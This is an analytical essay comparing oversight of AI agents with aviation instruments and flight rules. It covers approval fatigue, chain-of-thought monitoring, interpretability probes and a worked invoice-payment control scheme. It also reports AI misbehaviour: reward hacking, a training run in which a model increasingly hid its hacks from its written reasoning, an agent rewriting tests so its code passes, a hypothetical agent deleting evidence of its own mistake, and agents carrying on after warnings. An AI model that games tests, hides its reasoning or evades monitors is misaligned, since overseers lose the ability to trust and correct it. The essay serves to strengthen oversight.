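Air France already had an emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed. It required the pilots to switch off the automatic systems, set a known pitch and thrust from memory, and find out what was wrong once the aircraft was steady. Neither copilot called for it, though both had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier. That exercise did not include any of the error messages that filled the screen on the night of the accident.

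None of those messages reported that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. They listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think that flying too fast was the main danger. The autopilot failed obviously, as Bainbridge recommended, but the pilots had no clear indication of the cause.

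The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. Another alarm had been sounding for most of the time since the disconnection, and two brief stall warnings at the start may have seemed false. The stall warning then became misleading. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the airflow angle as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could bring the readings back and restart the warning. At least twice, the pilot reacted by raising the nose again, and the warning stopped.

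The captain's return was in effect a second handover. He had nearly 11,000 hours of experience, but when he returned, the aircraft was falling, alarms were sounding intermittently, and his two colleagues said they had tried everything. He would have had to question them to work out what had happened, and there was no time. Calling a more senior person is therefore a weak safeguard if that person has been away and the problem is urgent.

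BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and every crew kept the aircraft within its safe limits, so a single disaster does not show that such handovers usually fail. However, BEA found no sign that any of the crews had carried out the emergency procedure. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had considered the risk under control, partly because the procedure existed and earlier flights had ended safely. People who look only at the outcomes of handovers from an AI system could underestimate the risk in the same way.

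The computers detected that their inputs were unreliable and stopped relying on them, as a proposal for AI would require. The failure came afterwards, when nobody was ready to take over. The attitude instruments still worked, so an automatic system could in principle have held the wings level and kept pitch and thrust steady while the pilots worked out what was wrong.

### Approving and interrupting agents

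Stopping is easier for most software agents than for an aircraft. An agent drafting a report can save its work and wait until morning. Half-finished transactions and emergencies are exceptions. A failed service stays down while the agent waits, and an attacker inside a company's network will not pause while somebody reads an approval request.

Many agents ask permission as they work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most requests are harmless, so users get used to agreeing.

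Users approve 93 per cent of requests, according to *the human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. That alone does not show that they are careless, because most of the requests may deserve approval. A better test would be to insert requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

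Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt, so interruptions would probably rise with automatic approval even if users paid no more attention. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions were therefore ordinary steering, and the study does not count harmful actions that nobody noticed.

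The typical turn lasted 45 seconds, short enough for a person to follow. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Bainbridge thought people could keep an effective watch for no more than half an hour.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and another 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and the tests of abstention suggest the same.

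Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these estimates are right, stopping before the next action would usually do little harm, but about 8,000 of the actions could not be undone. People were involved less often in actions on complex tasks (67 per cent) than in those on the simplest tasks (87 per cent).

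These figures need some caution. Anthropic sells the agents and used its own model for the classification, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand. Almost half of the customers' agent activity was programming, where people can often test the work or undo a mistake before it causes harm.

Better agents may also leave their supervisors with less practice. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Bainbridge warned about this situation, and *AI and the ironies of automation*, an article by a software practitioner, applies the same warning to people who monitor agents doing office work.

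One response is to let software decide which actions need a person's approval. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and in August 2026 the software developer Willison called it a better solution than constant approval requests. But he noted that it would not have prevented the action in 11 per cent of cases, and he worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage. People may pay more attention to each request if there are fewer, but they get no chance to refuse an action that the software wrongly lets through.

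How well a person can take over also depends on what they were doing beforehand. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts users into five roles, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant gives the agent advice and feedback but may be unable to take control directly. The essay treats the user's role as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer who expects users to take over a failing task should therefore keep them involved, even if the agent could manage alone.

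### When to stop and when to hand over

For industrial plants, Bainbridge based the choice on how much it costs to shut down and how quickly a fault becomes dangerous. The same two factors work fairly well for agents and cars.

| Situation | Better default | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Stop automatically, then ask a person | An agent editing a copy of a program |
| Stopping is costly, but nothing will get much worse for several minutes | Hold things steady while a person works out what is wrong | An agent moving customers to a backup service |
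| Harm will follow within seconds | Use an automatic response prepared in advance | Disconnecting an infected computer from the network |
| Harm will follow within seconds and no reliable automatic response exists | Do not run the system | A self-driving car that cannot stop without its driver |

The automatic response can be very simple, like the backup controller in run-time assurance. Bainbridge allowed for one intermediate case, in which operators practise a fixed response so often on a realistic simulator that they can use it to gain time. Air France's emergency procedure was meant to work like this, but the copilots had not practised it enough, or in the right conditions, for it to become automatic.

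Even with plenty of time, a handover is useful only if the person has something the machine lacks. A driver in fog may see no better than the car's cameras. An AI agent with two contradictory invoices cannot tell which is right, but an employee can phone the supplier. Calling also helps guard against forged messages, provided the employee does not take the phone number from the invoice.

Regulation 157 requires the car to signal the driver to take over and to stop only if the driver doesn't respond, because stopping on a motorway is itself dangerous. For most agents, it is safer to stop first, at a point where the work can wait, and then hand over to someone who can take as long as they need. This is fairly easy within one database, because the software can group several changes so that either all take effect or none do. An agent that books a hotel with one company and a flight with another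 usually has no such protection, so its developers have to work out beforehand where it can safely pause.

A system that always stops when it is unsure has weaknesses. An attacker who learns what makes a defensive agent stop could disable it deliberately, for instance by feeding it confusing data. Stopped tasks also pile up, and an employee who finds 40 of them in the morning may approve them all without reading them, despite having far more time than the captain of Air France 447 had.

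## What could serve as instruments for the people overseeing an AI agent?

People who oversee AI agents do not yet have anything as dependable as a pilot's instruments. They mostly read the reasoning an agent writes and watch what it does, much as a VFR pilot looks out of the window. The written reasoning became a less complete record in 2026, because the best models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Probes of a model's internal activity might one day replace these methods, but they are not yet reliable enough to use alone.

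An agent often fails to detect its own mistakes, so its overseers need evidence that does not depend on its judgement. To take over from the agent, they also need to know what it has been doing.

### What qualifies a cockpit instrument

Instrument pilots believe the panel over their own sense of balance. Six properties justify that trust:

1. A known physical law links the reading to the quantity. An altimeter measures air pressure, which falls with height.
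2. Someone has calibrated the instrument against a known value. For IFR flight in controlled airspace, US rules require a test of the altimeter every 24 months.
3. The size of its error is known. The altimeter test allows 20 feet of error at sea level and 80 feet at 10,000 feet.
4. It does not depend on the pilot's impressions. A gyroscope responds to a turn that the inner ear has stopped sensing.
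5. The pilot can check it against an instrument that works differently. If the artificial horizon shows level wings while the compass heading keeps changing, something is wrong.
6. It shows when it has failed. Many electric instruments display a red flag when they lose power.

Real instruments do not always have the last property. Chapa (2021), in *Trust and Tech*, gives the example of a blocked pitot tube, the forward-facing tube that feeds the airspeed indicator. The indicator compares the pressure in the tube, *p*ₜ, with the pressure of the still air outside, *p*ₛ, and converts the difference to a speed using the density of air at sea level, *ρ*:

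*v* = √(2(*p*ₜ − *p*ₛ)/*ρ*)

If ice seals the tube completely, *p*ₜ stays fixed and the airspeed reading changes only with height. If an aircraft flying at 120 knots near sea level climbed 1,000 feet, its airspeed indicator would show about 190 knots, and a pilot who raised the nose to slow down could stall. Pilots learn to recognise this pattern, so they can still use the panel when one instrument is wrong.

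An overseer's main candidates for instruments are the agent's written reasoning, probes of the numbers inside the model, checks of its results against independent records, and alarms for unusual activity.

| | Written reasoning | Internal probes | Checks of results | Anomaly alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known link to the quantity | No, the text may not match the computation | Partial: exact numbers, uncertain meaning | Yes, if the result is measurable | To unusual activity, not to harm |
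| Calibration | Each developer uses its own tests | Against planted faults | Against planted errors | Against past activity |
| Known error | No | No | Only for the kinds of error planted | False alarms yes, misses no |
| Independence from the agent | No | From its text, not from its training | Yes, if the agent cannot alter the record | Yes, if the agent cannot alter the logs |
| Cross-check | Actions | Written reasoning | A second record | Results |
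| Visible sign of failure | No | No | Sometimes | Only if someone tests the alarm |

### Reading what the agent writes

Many language models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) likens this to showing one's working. A monitor, often another language model, reads the text and flags signs of trouble. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reported that this can be far more effective than watching only an agent's actions and outputs. In its tests on programming tasks, GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task properly.

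Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a "new and fragile opportunity". It is fragile because several things have to be true at once. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions:

1. The model writes its reasoning down and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. The text is in readable human language.
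3. The text matches the computation that the model performed.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour that the text reveals.
5. The monitor does better with the text than with the actions alone.

An altimeter meets the equivalent of the third condition because of physics, but a language model has no such guarantee. Even an accurate account of the steps a model took can leave out why it took them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes monitoring for "process", the steps a model took, from monitoring for "influence", the reason it behaved as it did. For example, an agent might correctly describe every command it used to delete a folder without mentioning that the folder held evidence of its earlier mistake.

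Many overseers cannot read the original text of a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives its customers summaries of the reasoning, and some of Anthropic's models show none by default. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold the full text, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. But a company that runs an agent may see much less of the reasoning than the developer does.

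### Why there is less to read

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that, on a new test, models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. This was fairly reassuring, because poor control should make it harder for models to hide anything there. However, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released before the test existed, turned out to have more of this control than any current model. Until it was tested, anyone monitoring it had no way of knowing this.

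In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's written reasoning. Davies and Bearman also cite Google's admission that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, although Google still considers its reasoning legible and informative. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected.

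OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by Wang and colleagues, suggests that much of this comes from ordinary progress. The researchers measured two things that make monitoring harder: how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down, and how well it can control what it writes. The first improved as the underlying model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *N* words or word fragments that actually come next, then

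perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicted words better would score lower. Developers try to reduce perplexity because doing so makes models more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that each reduction also lets models do more without visible reasoning.

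Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Journalists have reported that Astra is a "looped transformer", which can do more internal computation before it writes each word, though OpenAI has not definitively confirmed the report. Later training can also increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, but based on both, they expect models to become harder to monitor in this way as the models grow more intelligent.

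### A gauge that moved the wrong way

Training can also damage written reasoning by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results Cheng quotes, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning during training, but features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

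Suppose the number of hacks rose in line with those features. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned 89 and did not mention 11. By the end there would be 126, with 80 mentioned and 46 not mentioned. An overseer who counted only the mentioned hacks would record a fall of 10 per cent while the true number rose by 26 per cent, an error in direction like that of an airspeed indicator with a sealed tube.

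In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty was probably the cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

That policy removes only one source of damage. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists others, including reasoning that leaks into the grading by accident. Even if graders see only the final answer, training on that answer can change the reasoning, because the same model produces both.

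Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning *C* reduces uncertainty about the output *Y*:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

If half of a model's outputs are harmful, a reader who has not seen the reasoning has one bit of uncertainty about each. If seeing the reasoning lets the reader predict correctly 90 per cent of the time, for harmful and harmless outputs alike, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. The reduction of 0.53 bits is the mutual information. The method made it easier to monitor all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with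 undamaged reasoning.

This is encouraging because it improves the text without training the model against a monitor. But reasoning can predict an output accurately and still omit the motive for it. It is also unclear whether the method would work on a model that no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

### Reading the numbers inside

A model's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean. One common tool is a small classifier called a linear probe. Researchers record the activations *h* on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and find weights *w* and a constant *b* that separate the two groups. The probe then raises an alert when *w* · *h* + *b* exceeds a threshold.

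A probe on a model's activations looks more like an instrument than written reasoning does, because it can raise an alert while the model writes something reassuring. Researchers measure the activations exactly, but they are less sure what a reading means, because the label "deceptive" comes from their examples. The probe may have learned something else that those examples had in common, such as a nervous tone. Researchers also have to fit and test the probe again for each new model, whereas an altimeter works the same way in any aircraft.

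Another tool, the Jacobian lens, translates activations into words. It uses a matrix that records how a small change in each activation would change the model's later output, averaged over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. Cockpit instruments were refined in a similar way, but pilots did not have to depend on them while their makers were still learning which readings to discard.

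Calibrating an instrument requires cases where the right answer is known. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is a sensible test, although a fault that arises by itself in training may leave different traces from a planted one.

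In 2025 Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", and he set Anthropic the goal of being able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. When he wrote this, its researchers had found more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, they had found about 3 per cent at most.

The goal has since become more practical. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason was that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.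 Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques, including newer ones, as "poorly understood". These techniques are like a backup instrument that is useful but has no approved error figure.

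### Checking results and sounding alarms

An independent check of the result, such as comparing a bookkeeping agent's ledger with the bank statement, is the closest equivalent to a cockpit instrument. An overseer can measure how well the check works by planting errors. If it catches all 200 planted errors, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1.5 per cent of errors of that kind.

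That figure doesn't cover other kinds of error. A bank statement can confirm that a payment went out, but not that the company owed the money. Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no independent record. The check usually comes after the action, so it works best when someone can still reverse the mistake. The check stops being independent if the agent can edit the record, as a programming agent might by rewriting a test that its code fails.

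Anomaly alarms work sooner. Software can track how many files an agent opens, how much it spends or which outside systems it contacts, and raise an alert when any of these is far from normal. It can do this without any insight into the model. But the alarm can go off when the agent does something unusual but harmless, and it can miss harmful actions that look routine. It will also miss a mistake the agent has been making since its first day, because the record of normal behavior includes that mistake.

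An alarm may be silent because all is well or because the logging has stopped. Pilots check their warning lamps by pressing a test button that lights them. An overseer could similarly trigger a harmless anomaly at set times and pause the agent whenever the alarm doesn't go off.

An instrument also has to be switched on. Davies and Bearman discuss a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its monitor of written reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor was not running at the time. Aviation rules forbid pilots to set out under IFR unless the required instruments are working.

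### Can people learn to trust AI as pilots trust instruments?

Chapa, a US Air Force officer and pilot with a doctorate in philosophy, argues that the military could learn to trust AI much as pilots learned to trust their instruments. He distinguishes whether a system deserves trust from whether the people using it will trust it.

Aviation had usable instruments years before the US army required its student pilots to learn them. In 1929 Jimmy Doolittle, an army pilot, flew an entire flight, including the landing, with a hood over his cockpit blocking his view. By 1932 US commercial pilots had to complete extensive instrument training. Yet in the autumn of 1941, when a student asked an army instructor about the instruments, he was told not to "mess with those things". The army entered the war with many pilots who could not fly in cloud, and by 1943 it required its students to pass an instrument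 test. Chapa blames the delay on a lack of institutional will, and wants the military to avoid repeating it by buying AI training from industry.

He argues that operators would still need to know enough about a system to recognise its faults, as pilots learn to recognise a blocked pitot tube. His example is an image classifier trained on photographs in which men made up 30 per cent of the people cooking. It labelled only 16 per cent of the people cooking as men, so it had exaggerated the bias in its data. The experts who found this knew what to look for, and an ordinary user might have missed it.

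The comparison is weaker on whether the tools for overseeing AI deserve the same trust. Pilots can trust flight instruments because they are certified and rely on physics that doesn't change with the pilot's training. A gyroscope resists tilting because it spins, and rewards don't shape its reading. Developers do reward models for their results, and Google's training run shows that this pressure can change a model's written reasoning until it misleads readers. Each new model may also need new probes and tests, so an overseer who has learned to read one model's reasoning could be falsely confident about reading its successor's.

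Chapa anticipates part of this objection. He wants developers to show that a system is trustworthy before operators rely on it, and to examine it again whenever they train it on new data. The objection is therefore mostly about timing, because teaching people to believe a reading over their own impressions makes them safer only after someone has established that the reading is right.

Certification would need common measurements, which do not exist yet. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report one indicator for each of their five conditions and give qualified outsiders access to the full reasoning to check the results. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each left out at least one indicator, although every indicator had been reported by at least one of them. Disclosure alone may not be enough, since OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor, then released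 it despite heavy criticism.

### Less visibility, less autonomy

Overseers can already build something close to an instrument for narrow tasks that have independent records. There is no equivalent of instrument flight rules for agents in general, because nobody has agreed on which instruments to use, how much error to permit or who should certify them. An agent that becomes harder to inspect should therefore get less autonomy for now, unless another tested source of evidence compensates for what overseers can no longer see.

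Suppose an overseer plants 200 harmful actions in test runs. A monitor that sees only the agent's actions catches 120 of them, while one that also reads its reasoning catches 170 and misses 15 per cent. With the next model, the reasoning is less informative, so the second monitor catches only 130 and misses 35 per cent. If *N* is the number of actions the agent takes without a person's approval, *h* the share that are harmful and *m* the share of those that the monitor misses, the expected number of undetected harmful actions is *N* × *h* × *m*. If *h* is the same for both models, the overseer has to cut *N* to 15/35 of its former value, or about 43 per cent, to keep that number constant.

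The new model might well be better behaved, and an agent can show less of its reasoning without doing anything wrong. An aircraft in cloud may likewise be flying level, but the pilot cannot tell without instruments. When overseers see less of an agent's reasoning, it is harder for them to tell what share of its actions are harmful.

An agent with less autonomy gets less done, and its overseers have more requests to approve, which they may stop reading carefully. A company that limits its agents' autonomy could lose customers to one that does not. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) nevertheless argues that progress in what AI can do must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it.

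A rule that gave agents autonomy for writing reasoning that looked clear and harmless could make things worse, because developers would have a reason to train agents to write it. Google's accident shows what such training can lead to. Basing autonomy on how many planted faults the overseers catch would be safer, provided the developers do not train on those faults. An agent could then keep most of its freedom without writing down its reasoning, if overseers could confirm its results with a bank statement.

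## What would weather minima, ratings and exits look like for a software agent?

A company could write minima, a rating and an exit procedure today for an agent with a narrow job, such as paying supplier invoices. Proposals published in 2025 and 2026 describe most of the parts, but they are mainly designs, and nobody appears to have tested a complete scheme. In the invoice example below, the scheme stops the agent from paying on an unreadable scan and will often stop it at a new kind of invoice, but a good forgery can still get through.

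### What the proposals specify

The closest design to flight rules for agents is in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Its operational design domain covers physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, context such as the time of day, the rules in force, and social limits such as privacy. In the running example, a care-home robot has to visit three residents' rooms. It may use a dim corridor if it slows down, but it may not enter a room where a clinical procedure is under way, even though it physically could.

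A monitor estimates the state of the world, and a deterministic rule uses that estimate to set the agent's status to nominal, degraded or minimal risk condition. A degraded agent keeps working, but with less autonomy, fewer permitted actions or a shorter stretch of work before its next checkpoint. An agent in a minimal risk condition carries out a response planned in advance.

The weakness is the estimate. The paper admits that the verdict may be unreliable once conditions drift away from those under which somebody certified the domain, and it leaves this problem open. It also gives a formula for the safety of the whole system. One layer checks the plan against the user's intent and the rules, another checks the world against the domain, and a third controls execution. If they keep their guarantees with probabilities *p*ᵤ, *p*ₒ and *p*_f, then

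probability that all three hold ≥ *p*ᵤ + *p*ₒ + *p*_f − 2

If the probability for each layer is 99 per cent, the combined probability is at least 97 per cent, which still allows up to 300 failures in 10,000 tasks. Nobody yet knows how to estimate these probabilities reliably for a language model agent, because each of its steps depends on the steps before it.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's domain mainly by the job it does, and gives an open-ended list of 52 candidate uses in finance. An agent should recognise when a request or situation falls outside its assessed use, then halt, refuse or escalate, as its Profile specifies. The Profile, a record for one agent in one deployment, also states how much the agent does without a person, which of twelve classes of action it may and may not take, and which controls contain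 it.

The twelve classes range from reading data to creating other agents, and the paper grades them mainly by how hard they are to undo. It counts moving funds as irreversible. In its payments example, an agent investigates problem payments at a bank but may not move any money, so letting an agent pay invoices is a bolder step than the example takes.

Other proposals concentrate on autonomy. One is the scale of five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, write each rung of autonomy as a contract:

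*C* = (*T*, *R*, *G*, *U*, *B*)

*T* is the set of tools the agent may use, and *R* is the evidence it must collect first. *G* is the set of checks it cannot bypass, *U* covers how it introduces, reverses and records a change, and *B* limits its time, cost and risk. The contract is the more useful of the two for writing minima, because someone who knows only that a user is an "approver" doesn't know what to check before approving.

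The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, turns similar ideas into a form for companies to complete. Companies sort the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For each action with serious consequences, they record whether it can be reversed, who approves it and who deals with problems.

| Proposal | Main contribution | Evidence so far |
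|---|---|---|
| *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* | Certified domain with three states | Design with illustrative numbers |
| Hsu and colleagues | List of uses, classes of action, events that void approval | Working draft; trials still to come |
| Bilal and colleagues | Rungs of autonomy as contracts | Template; others have tested some parts |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | User roles and autonomy certificates | Design |
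| World Economic Forum | Written authorisation for each deployment | Guidance from workshops and interviews |

The best evidence on testing comes from Bilal and colleagues' review of 185 sources on running computer networks and IT services. They found 13 operational systems built on language models. One only retrieved information, seven diagnosed faults, and five could propose changes or make limited ones. No study had tested the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and reversing it. Network engineers have unusually good tools for checking a change before they make it, so other fields, including payments, may well be further behind.

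### Five minima for paying an invoice

Suppose a company receives about 1,000 invoices a month by email. It wants an agent to read them, compare them with its orders and arrange payment. The figures here are invented, but the company could set its minima like this:

| Minimum | Signal | What reads the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated sender | A valid digital signature from the supplier's email domain, and an address in the supplier register | The mail server |
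| Invoice matches an order | Supplier, quantity and price agree with the order and with the warehouse's record of delivery | The accounting system |
| Amount within the limit | No more than $5,000 an invoice and $20,000 a day | The payment service |
| Logging live | A test entry reaches a log that the agent cannot edit, once a minute | A separate monitoring program |
| Reviewer reachable | A named employee has answered a test message in the past hour | The duty roster system |

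The agent does not read these signals itself, because it could misjudge them or an attacker could persuade it to ignore them. Bilal and colleagues suggest treating policies and verified records as authoritative evidence, manuals and support tickets as advisory, and text from outside as untrusted. The agent can learn from an email that an invoice exists, but it should not pay until the company's own records confirm the invoice.

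The minimum for a reviewer exists so that the agent has an exit. A routine invoice needs no human help, but the agent should not start on one when nobody could take over. This rule would stop payments at night and at weekends, which matters little when suppliers allow several weeks to pay.

The limit on invoice amounts depends on how much the company can afford to lose and how many invoices its employees can check. If a $5,000 limit left employees 200 of the 1,000 invoices to check, they would spend about 17 hours a month on them, at five minutes each. If a $1,000 limit left them 500, checking would take about 42 hours, and they might start approving invoices without reading them.

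### Acting alone, acting with a clearance, and holding

The minima then determine how much the agent may do.

| Regime | Conditions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | All five minima hold | The agent prepares the payment and the payment service sends it |
| Act with a clearance | The sender is authenticated, logging is live and a reviewer is reachable, but the invoice does not match an order or exceeds the limit | The agent prepares a pending payment, and an employee checks it independently before clearing it |
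| Hold | The sender is not authenticated, logging has stopped or no reviewer is reachable | The agent may sort documents but prepares no payments |

If an invoice comes from an unauthenticated sender, only that invoice goes on hold. If logging fails or no reviewer is available, all payments stop. The company could also stop all payments if the share of invoices that fail to match jumps from its usual 2 per cent to 10 per cent, since the scanner or the agent may have developed a fault.

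The reviewer could check independently by phoning the supplier on the number in the original contract. Each clearance covers one invoice and one amount and expires at the end of the day. The payment service rejects any payment that differs from its clearance.

*KAIJU* (2026) describes a similar mechanism called "delegated clearance". A gate outside the language model sends a request to another service and allows or blocks the action based on the yes-or-no answer. When the gate blocks an action, it reports only that the step failed, which makes it harder for the model to reword the request until it passes. But without the reason, the agent cannot ask the supplier for whatever is missing. The payment service could solve this by sending the reason to the reviewer.

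*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, which always stops the work at a fixed point, from an escalation, which happens when the agent decides it needs help. The minima should work as checkpoints, because agents in tests often carried on after a warning. Escalation is still useful for problems that no minimum covers.

Safin and Balta also treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it, so a reviewer's approval does not make a payment easier to undo. In this scheme, the agent creates only pending payments, which an employee can delete, and a much simpler program takes the irreversible step of making the payment.

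### Writing the exit in advance

If a hold begins after the bank has paid a supplier but before the ledger shows the payment, an employee may pay the invoice again. The company therefore has to decide beforehand what happens to payments at each stage, much as the Illinois pilots had their escape settings marked in advance.

| Stage of the payment | What happens when a hold begins |
|---|---|
| The agent is still preparing it | It stays as a draft |
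| Ready, but not yet sent to the bank | The payment service returns it to draft |
| Sent, with no reply from the bank | The payment service asks the bank about that payment's reference number and never sends it again by itself |
| Confirmed by the bank | The payment service records it in the ledger |

The payment service carries out the exit, because the agent may be what has failed:

1. It withdraws the agent's permission to create payments.
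2. It deals with existing payments as in the table.
3. It sends the reviewer the reason for the hold and a list of every unfinished payment.
4. An employee finds the cause and runs a test invoice.
5. The employee restores the permission, and the system checks every draft again from the beginning.

Drafts need the second check because an order or a supplier's details may have changed during the hold.

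The monitoring program could fail without anyone noticing. Hsu and colleagues list 55 controls, including credentials that expire after a set time. If the agent's permission lasted ten minutes and only the monitor could renew it, the agent would go into a hold at most ten minutes after the monitor failed. The daily limit would still apply during that time.

The World Economic Forum advises companies to test, before an agent goes live, whether they can pause it, revoke its access and shut it down. For invoices, a company could set up small payments at every stage, deliberately cut the logging and check whether each payment ends up where it should according to the table.

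### A narrow exception

Some legitimate work will always fall below the minima. If a local plumber's email provider doesn't sign messages, the agent can never handle the plumber's invoices. Without a formal exception, employees will probably work around the rule, for example by forwarding the invoice from an authenticated address.

The company could model its exceptions on special VFR, which relaxes some limits and adds conditions in return. For example, the finance director could allow unsigned invoices from one named supplier for 90 days. Each invoice would have to match an order and be for no more than $500, and an employee would have to confirm it by telephone. Nobody could relax another minimum at the same time, and no exception would apply while logging was down.

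The company should also count how often it uses exceptions. If a tenth of all invoices need one, the minimum is set at the wrong level.

### Three difficult invoices

A smudge covers the total on a scanned supplier's invoice. Without the total, the invoice can't be matched to its order, so it goes to the reviewer, who asks the supplier for a clean copy.

This works only if the agent cannot see the order while it reads the invoice. Language models often make up missing facts, and the agent could fill in a missing total with the plausible figure from the order. The accounting system would then compare the order with itself and find a perfect match. A separate program should therefore extract the figures before the agent has access to the order.

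The agent receives a type of invoice it has never handled. A builder bills $4,000 for finished work. The invoice matches the order, but a line at the bottom allows the company to keep back 10 per cent until an inspection. All five minima are met, so the agent pays the full $4,000, which is $400 more than it should have.

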